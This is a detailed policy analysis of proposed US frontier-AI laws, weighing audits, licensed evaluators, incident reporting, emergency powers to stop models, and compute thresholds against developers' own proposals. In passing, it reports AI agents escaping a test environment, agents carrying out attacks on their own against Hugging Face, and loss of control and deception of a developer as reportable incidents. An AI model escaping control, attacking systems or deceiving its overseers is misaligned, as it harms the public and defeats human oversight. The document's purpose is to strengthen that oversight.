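Large developers would have to hire an experienced auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would not need a federal license. The very largest developers would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, draws this distinction between auditors and evaluators in its analysis of the bill.

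"Good enough" has an unusual definition. An evaluator would have to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, the model passes when:

B > p × H

A model with a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would therefore pass if its expected benefits exceeded $100 billion, though few people would call it safe. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. The developer and its customers would receive many of them, while everyone would bear the risk. The under secretary might prevent this by setting strict minimum requirements for evaluations, but a developer could argue in court that those requirements had to respect the balance Congress wrote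 into the definition.

The evaluator would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. A redacted version would become public within 30 days. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the evaluator would have to report that within a week.

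The bill leaves the under secretary to write rules on when a developer must make the recommended corrections. Without strong rules, a developer could respond with a plan to do very little, accept an unfavorable opinion, and keep the model on sale, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

Evaluators would have a strong reason to be careful, because the under secretary would have to revoke the license of any evaluator that approved a model with inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. But people harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue a licensed evaluator, because they would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury.

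The evaluations would also start later than under the draft, which required the first within a year of enactment. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year from when the under secretary first licenses an evaluator able to take on the work, but sets no deadline for that license. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July. If the first license followed in December 2027, the largest developers could wait until December 2028 to hire an evaluator.

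### Reporting an escape

Unlike California's law, the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI's July break-ins would therefore probably have required a federal report, though the bill doesn't define loss of control. The Canary Institute wants Congress to specify that the term includes an escape from a test environment.

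The FRONTIER Act would require the report to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use, leaving any further questions to regulation. Commerce would learn of an escape within three days, but it would have no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, so it would depend largely on the developer to explain why the escape happened. The Canary Institute compares this arrangement with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, can compel evidence after a crash.

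The bill's list of catastrophic risks is also slightly longer than the states' because it includes help with cyber weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A model that gave a human hacker new and devastating tools could count as a catastrophic risk, while the state definitions focus on attacks that a model carries out with little human oversight. But the FRONTIER Act restores the requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident.

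### Could an official stop a release?

No developer would need the government's permission to release a model. But the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover all frontier developers, not only the largest, and could take effect before a model's release. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

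The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could act without warning if the danger was too imminent. Suppose a provisional order took effect on 1 March. The developer could request a hearing by 11 March, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest. A final order issued that day could last until 14 July, and the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding each time.

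Courts could do little in the first few weeks, because until the secretary issued a final order, they could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's October draft, a judge would have decided every question from the beginning. Violating an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

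Both texts depend on the word "imminent", but the FRONTIER Act defines it more broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that definition, a model that gives real help to bioterrorists arguably poses a present risk even if an attack is a year away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. The secretary would probably decide the question first, and a court might not consider it for weeks.

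The secretary might not hear of a danger in time, and would not have to act on it in any case. A licensed evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but only about five companies would have such an evaluator. Other developers would send incident reports to the under secretary, who would not have to pass them on.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute guesses that Congress wanted to take some control back from the executive branch. The clause might not have prevented June's order against Fable and Mythos, though, because it doesn't cover ordinary national security concerns, such as a jailbreak. An administration could defend a similar order on those grounds.

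### Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act

In November, Trahan began changing the bill. According to Politico, as summarized by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

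The provisions on recursive self-improvement would fill a gap. The July bill would already require large developers to send Commerce a summary of the risks of their internal models, usually every three months, and would have licensed evaluators examine internal use at the largest companies. But those duties cover the catastrophic risks listed in the bill, and automated AI research is not one of them. A company could hand most of its research to its own models without having to disclose it. Trahan's revision would require the company to disclose that work. It would not require the slowdown that Amodei proposed later that month.

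On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a second plan, an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks on developers' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could impose civil penalties and use a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections.

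The sponsors were still writing the bill and asking experts and the relevant committees for advice, so it had no number and no committee referral. Its emergency power could be broader or narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, depending on how lawyers define "serious" and "immediate". Maloy's support is probably the most politically significant thing about the outline. She is a Republican from Utah who wants her state to be able to set its own safeguards, a position Obernolte had not accepted.

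By November, Jacobs and Beyer wanted a power to shut models down, but in March they had asked for much less. With Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, they had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would require developers to disclose how they build, train and deploy their models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026).

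### Mandatory government testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The bill would require the Department of Energy to start testing advanced models within 90 days of enactment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers to hand over the materials needed for testing before they release a model. The department runs the national laboratories, which already have large computers and nuclear weapons experts.

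Under S. 2938, a developer that refused to comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure as a maximum. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter lists no later action. The bill shows that a conservative Republican was willing to support mandatory federal testing long before the summer's break-ins, but it doesn't show that many others would be.

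A newer House bill would come closer to requiring approval for each release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information on training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

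Gottheimer's bill would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order a legal requirement. Like OpenAI's plan, it has the weakness that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. It also focuses on what people could do with a model, and a review of weapons capabilities might not reveal that agents would act on their own, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Gottheimer opposes leaving the review to private evaluators because he thinks they lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

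The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already in use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

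The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also allows for moving a service to a backup or an earlier version of a model, which matters if a hospital or power company depends on it. The posted copy is dated 13 July, so the sponsors didn't write the bill in response to OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' escape later that month, though the disclosure may have helped them attract attention.

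Congress would need to reconcile this bill with the FRONTIER Act to pass both. This bill would let Homeland Security stop a catastrophic model, while the FRONTIER Act would leave that decision to Commerce unless another law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. The sponsors would have to choose one department or write a rule for dividing the work.

### Bans and federal charters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops it, and compares this with the treatment of illegal nuclear weapons work. The sponsors' goal is clearer than how a court could enforce the ban. Prosecutors can identify a nuclear weapon much more easily than a superintelligent model. A criminal law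 would also need a test that developers could apply before training, but companies often discover what a model can do only afterwards.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed requiring AI companies themselves to get federal permission to operate. Under her National AI Charter Act, companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and a new federal authority would license smaller ones. High-risk systems would need approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework doesn't define an AI company. Jayapal released the framework on 1 October but had not introduced it as a bill.

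### Lighter bills and the White House recommendations

Moran also sponsors a much narrower bill, the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would require certain developers to send reports to the secretary of commerce. It could give the government information about escapes and attacks without Congress first having to decide who should audit developers or who should be able to stop them. Moran sponsors both this and the kill switch bill, so supporting a light measure doesn't necessarily mean opposing a strict one.

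Other Republicans have focused on creating a single national system. The Future of Privacy Forum counts Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act among the broader attempts at this. Biometric Update reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal rules mainly to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has been in his committee since 2025.

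In legislative recommendations dated 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from enforcing AI safety and discrimination rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would satisfy only part of that request. It targets the three state frontier laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but leaves states free to apply civil rights law to businesses that use AI. In return, it would impose the kind of duties the White House had resisted. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws survive, which would make the bill even less attractive to the administration.

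### Which bills are moving?

| Measure | Lead sponsors | Furthest known stage | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | In House committees; Trahan revising it | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline | Dangerous models, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | In House committees | Release, until the developer follows NSA recommendations |
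| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced in the House | Operation of a dangerous system |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | In Senate committee since September 2025 | Release without the required testing |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (D) | Framework | Unlicensed companies and unapproved high-risk systems |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Proposal | All development of superintelligence |

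Only the parts of the June package that went through the Science Committee had clearly advanced, and they don't contain the main duties on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act had made the next most progress, because their sponsors were negotiating and revising the text to win support. The proposals from Sanders and Casar and from Jayapal are mainly a way for their sponsors to state a position. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is detailed enough to enact, but after 14 months without committee action, it too has mostly served that purpose.

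The prospects of the bills from Gottheimer and Lieu, which would let the government stop a model, are harder to judge. Neither bill had advanced beyond introduction, but both men help lead the Democratic AI commission that rejected the June draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats won the House, they would probably use their party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Gottheimer and Lieu are likely to help shape that framework. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

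Little time was left to pass any of the bills in the old Congress. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he hadn't yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor". He and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Lau and colleagues report that in November, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, another California Democrat, started a bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to write bills and advise Congress after serious incidents.

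The AI measures with the best chance of passing before January concern computer chips. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding export restrictions to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. The options included parts of the three bills Amodei had endorsed. One of those bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. These restrictions could slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't require an American company to test a model or report an escape.

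## How wide is the gap, provision by provision?

By December 2026, Anthropic and the sponsors of several bills agreed that some federal authority should be able to stop a dangerous model, but disagreed about how dangerous it would have to be and who would decide. Amodei's November principles would let the government intervene earliest, while the bills are much more specific about deadlines, fines and enforcement.

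| | Federal policy now | FRONTIER Act | Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's October draft | Anthropic's November principles | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that volunteer; the NSA selects models by hacking ability | Above 10^26 FLOPs; heavier duties depend on revenue and spending | Above 10^26 FLOPs | Probably above 10^25 FLOPs, with a revenue or spending test | Developers at or near the frontier | Models that reach set benchmark scores |
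| Testing | CAISI and other agencies, voluntarily | Developer; also a licensed evaluator at the very largest | Energy Department | Developer and a registered evaluator | Government or a licensed third party | The body; voluntary at first |
| Blocking authority | No dedicated power; Commerce used export controls in June | Secretary of commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Only against developers that don't cooperate with testing | Federal judge, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Government, for an unacceptable risk | The body, once its tests become mandatory |
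| Reporting | No general duty | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | Whatever the department requests | Incidents; evaluator reports an imminent risk within 72 hours | Serious incidents, with no deadline given | Model shared up to 30 days before release |
| Penalties | None for declining to take part | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day | Contempt of court for defying a judge | Not specified | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are mandatory |
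| Internal deployment | Voluntary controls at six companies | Risk summaries, usually every three months; emergency orders | No separate rule | A judge could stop it | Risk assessment at the start; government could stop it | Tests come before release |
| Limits on pace | None | None | None | None | Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps improve others | Possible coordinated slowdown |
| State law | Remains in force; the Justice Department can challenge it | Bars rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No preemption | Overrides rules on the same three subjects | Mostly a federal floor | Not addressed |

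We infer what the October draft covers from the June framework, because Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as putting that framework's ideas into legislative form.

The proposals also differ on security and liability. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to set minimum requirements for every part of a safety framework, including how a developer protects its model weights. The states set no standard for protecting weights. Amodei wants testers to check how well companies protect their models and algorithms, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would also keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed every AI rule.

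### A biological danger at a $2 billion developer

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Before release, an outside evaluator finds that the model could materially help someone carry out a biological attack.

Under current federal policy, nobody has to tell the government about the danger. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking, so the model might not qualify for review under the June order. CAISI might discover the danger on its own if the developer had agreed to testing, but it couldn't stop the release. Officials could ask the developer to wait, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

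Commerce could also repeat what it did to Anthropic and require a license for foreigners to use the model. No published standard sets how much evidence of danger officials would need. A developer would not be fined for refusing a request, but an export violation can bring a fine of twice the value of the transaction.

Whether a company counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act depends partly on its recent history. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a company needs $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. A company with revenue of $200 million, then $800 million, then $2 billion would fall short, with a total of $3 billion. If its revenue had been $2 billion in each of the three years, its total would be $6 billion and it would meet the revenue requirement.

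The evaluator at the faster-growing company would have no duty to warn the secretary of commerce, because only licensed evaluators at very large developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The finding would also not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and the model has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer.

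Commerce would therefore probably learn of the danger through routine disclosures. The developer would have to summarize the risks of internal use, usually every three months, and publish its risk assessments by the day it released the model. The secretary could legally block the release but might not learn of the danger until that day.

A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The evaluator's finding might not be enough, since the bill counts help with a weapon only if that help isn't publicly available. The order could also be narrow, such as one allowing the release on condition that the developer added a filter for dangerous biology questions.

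If the developer released the model without publishing its assessments, it could owe $1 million a day. After 30 days that would be $30 million, or 1.5 percent of its annual revenue. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost $300 million, or 15 percent, and anyone who willfully directed the violation could go to prison.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no revenue test, so this developer would have to join the Energy Department's program. The department could discover the danger in its classified tests, but the bill's text on Congress.gov bans release only by developers that stay out of the program or withhold materials the department requests. A developer that cooperated fully could receive a report describing the biological danger and release the model the next day. A developer that released it without cooperating would face penalties of at least $30 million over 30 days, with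 no maximum.

Anthropic's October draft would probably get the warning to Commerce faster if the evaluator considered the danger imminent. CNA reports that the evaluator would have 72 hours from the end of its assessment to send it. Commerce would then have to convince a federal judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. A developer that ignored the judge's order would be in contempt of court, and the judge would set the fine. The 72-hour deadline and the judge's power might not apply if the evaluator expected an attack in a year or two.

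Under the November principles, the government could block the release without showing that an attack was close. It could also act because the model had reached a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, which describes this case well. Amodei didn't say how quickly anyone would have to tell the government or what the penalties for violations would be, so a developer couldn't yet calculate what it would face for defying the government for 30 days.

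The body Hassabis proposes would test models for biological dangers itself. In the voluntary stage, a developer could release a model despite a bad result. In the mandatory stage, a failed test alone would keep the model off the US market. That delay could cost the developer more than the fines in the bills. If the model would have brought in half the company's revenue, all from American customers, a 30-day delay would cost about $82 million.

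### The same danger in a smaller model

Now suppose the model took only 5 × 10^25 FLOPs to train, about the compute needed to train a 500-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. The evaluator's finding is the same.

The model would fall outside both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The developer wouldn't have to report on it or submit it for testing, and the secretary of commerce generally couldn't issue an emergency order against it. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for a smaller model trained substantially on the outputs of a larger one already under an order.

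The smaller model would still be five times above the threshold in Anthropic's June framework, so its developer would have to test it for biological risks and let an independent evaluator examine it. The October draft's 72-hour rule would also apply if the draft kept the June threshold. Under Hassabis's plan, coverage would depend on the model's benchmark scores. Under the November principles, it would depend on how close the model's abilities were to the frontier. Export controls have no compute threshold, so Commerce could use them against either model.

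This difference would matter more as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match the larger model with less than 10^26 FLOPs after about two years and four months. The under secretary could not lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold in response. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the secretary of energy propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. Anthropic suggested that Congress might eventually need a threshold based on capability.

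A lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little danger. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would spare most small companies from the rules, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

### Where the companies want more than the bills require

The clearest difference over blocking authority is now how much danger is required. The FRONTIER Act already covers development, release and internal use, but only if the risk is imminent. Amodei would let the government act against any "unacceptable" risk. Hassabis's plan would eventually make passing a test a condition of sale, so officials wouldn't have to prove that an attack was approaching. Gottheimer's bill, which requires NSA review, comes closest to that plan.

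In July, ARI wrote that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks involved. The FRONTIER Act, introduced late that month, only partly fills this gap. It tests whether safety practices are adequate only for the very largest developers, and it lets the under secretary decide when they must fix any problems. Amodei's fifth principle is more direct, because a developer whose safeguards fell short could lose permission to train or deploy the model.

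Amodei also wants developers to assess the risks of internal models earlier, from the start of training. Under the FRONTIER Act's usual schedule, a developer could start using a model internally in early January and not send Commerce a summary of the risks until the end of March. By then the model might have spent nearly three months writing code and running experiments.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is weaker on this point. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The Energy Department could request the weights of a model still in training, but only if it knew the model existed.

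Neither the bills in the table nor Trahan's planned revision would make a developer wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has already accepted some delay voluntarily. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic would wait longer if those improvements were still inadequate in January. Because the delay is voluntary, Anthropic can decide when the improvements are good enough.

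### Where the bills require more than the companies want

The FRONTIER Act would give officials enforcement powers that Anthropic's proposals lack or leave vague. The under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident or a major change to a model. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue for penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause theirs. States would therefore keep a role even though the bill would override their own rules on these subjects.

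The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would give the government more direct access to a developer's secrets than Anthropic's June framework would. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, weights and training data, while the framework would not let even independent evaluators copy or keep confidential information. The bill would also have the department prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization.

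Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, which goes further than anything the three leading developers have proposed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their summary, which defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A broad reading of that definition could cover models the companies already have. Developers would need a narrower one to know what they could legally build.

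Anthropic may also have resisted a stronger federal power in private. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put the senators' planned bill on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic may have objected to how the power would work rather than to blocking models at all. If the report is right, two senior Republicans were considering a power that Anthropic thought went too far.

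### Is Anthropic's October draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main areas. thezvi quotes him as saying that the draft gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a much weaker power to shut a model down in an emergency.

Bullock is right about the rules. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license and supervise evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

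Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis of the June House draft, that auditors paid by developers have an incentive to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Without detailed rules, he argues, the main deterrent to hiring a lenient auditor would be the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. In the biological example, a lenient evaluator might never report the danger, in which case the draft's 72-hour deadline would never start.

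thezvi is also right about emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a model immediately and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would make Commerce persuade a judge first. He notes that going to court need not take long, since under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. But he thinks frontier models are dangerous enough that the government should shut them down before arguing its case.

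According to Bullock, one reason to prefer the weaker version is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse the powers that Anthropic left out. The Fable ban makes this concern more than hypothetical. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by requiring the secretary to give reasons and show evidence, and by making orders expire. But a wrongly targeted developer could still lose weeks of sales before an ordinary court challenge began.

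Bullock praises the draft's continuous evaluation and access to information but warns that the access rules could violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The FRONTIER Act already gives auditors broad access at every large developer, but it requires ongoing assessment only at the very largest. Anthropic's draft would therefore make the most difference at companies just below that level.

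The $2 billion developer is one of those companies. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would require the developer's evaluator to report an imminent biological danger to the Commerce Department. Business Today reports that the draft also includes whistleblower protections, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

Bullock's overall judgment still holds, because an early warning is much less useful if it depends on a lenient evaluator and officials can rarely use the power it triggers. Congress could fix the FRONTIER Act's weakness by extending the 72-hour duty to evaluators at all large developers. Fixing the draft's problems would take more work, because Congress would have to create a system for supervising evaluators and rewrite the power to stop a model.

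### How well the June claim holds up

Axios wrote in June that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. That was true of blocking authority, which the House discussion draft did not include. Bullock thought that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's recommendations under the draft. Anthropic's lower compute threshold and revenue-based fines also went beyond the draft.

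The claim that developers' proposals exceed federal policy was much weaker on audits and testing. The House draft required licensed evaluators, which Anthropic had only suggested exploring. Both the draft and Anthropic's proposal allowed 15 days for most incident reports, but the draft also required emergencies to be reported within 24 hours. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed mandatory federal testing nine months earlier. According to Bullock, senior administration officials had considered a licensing system like the one for new drugs, though Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

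By December, Anthropic's June framework no longer went far beyond the bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop training and internal use, while the framework's main option would have let it stop only deployment. The framework still had a lower threshold for intervention, because an agency could act on a significant risk or a missing evaluation without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The October draft dropped that lower threshold.

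The November principles opened a new gap by proposing three things that no bill in the table would do: let the government stop training when no danger is imminent, require a waiting period before a model helps improve its successors, and give evaluators a permanent place inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Axios's claim would be fair if it applied only to those ideas. But the FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsors had already accepted the most radical part of Anthropic's June proposal, that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model.

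## What became of earlier proposals that went beyond existing law?

Since 2023, politicians and developers have repeatedly proposed licensing frontier models or banning the release of dangerous ones, but none of those proposals has become American law. Three states passed weaker laws, two of them only after legislators or governors removed stricter provisions. This record suggests that the most demanding of the 2026 proposals will fail too, but it is short and mostly predates Mythos and the July break-ins.

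### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He said the agency could also revoke licenses, as reported in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). He was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which asked the government to "consider" licensing or registration for the most capable models. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties, including Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Richard Durbin, supported a new agency.

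In July, Amodei (2023) argued to the same subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, that new models should have to pass safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that now houses CAISI, oversee the tests. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome".

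His 2023 request was close to the principles he published in November 2026. It was also specific, which complicates his later explanation that Anthropic had asked only for disclosure because it was unsure what else to ask for. But he told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, so he may have decided that a law could not yet depend on it.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published their own licensing plan that September. It fills only five paragraphs in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent body. To get a license, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

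Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. The senators' bill on testing frontier models, S. 2938, came two years later and replaced the proposed license with tests by the Energy Department.

By then Altman had changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. In its June 2026 plan, which would let developers decide whether to release their models, OpenAI still asked for less than Altman had in 2023.

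The events of 2023 show that public support from leading developers and senators of both parties isn't enough to produce a law. They are weaker evidence about whether licensing itself could pass, because Congress never had a licensing bill to vote on.

### President Biden's reporting order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order, without Congress, directing the Commerce Department to make developers report their plans for training very powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

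Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in 10^6 seconds, or slightly less than 12 days.

Biden's AI order gave nobody the power to stop a model, and the legal basis for even its reporting requirement was disputed. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry to meet defense needs. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors free markets, argued that previous presidents had used the act for shortages of physical goods and that it didn't authorize parts of the AI order.

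Commerce first sent developers a mandatory survey, then proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 (Inside Government Contracts, 2024). Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A statute would have been much harder to remove, because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST to test models, survived under a new name. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S*, 2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". But Commerce kept the office in NIST and left it in charge of voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological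 and chemical dangers. It also added new tasks, such as looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad.

In the fall of 2026 the administration renamed the office again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The office has survived, but its independence is less certain. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

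Trump cancelled the compulsory reporting, and the testing that continued was voluntary. Legislators later reused the 10^26 threshold, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order he had revoked.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

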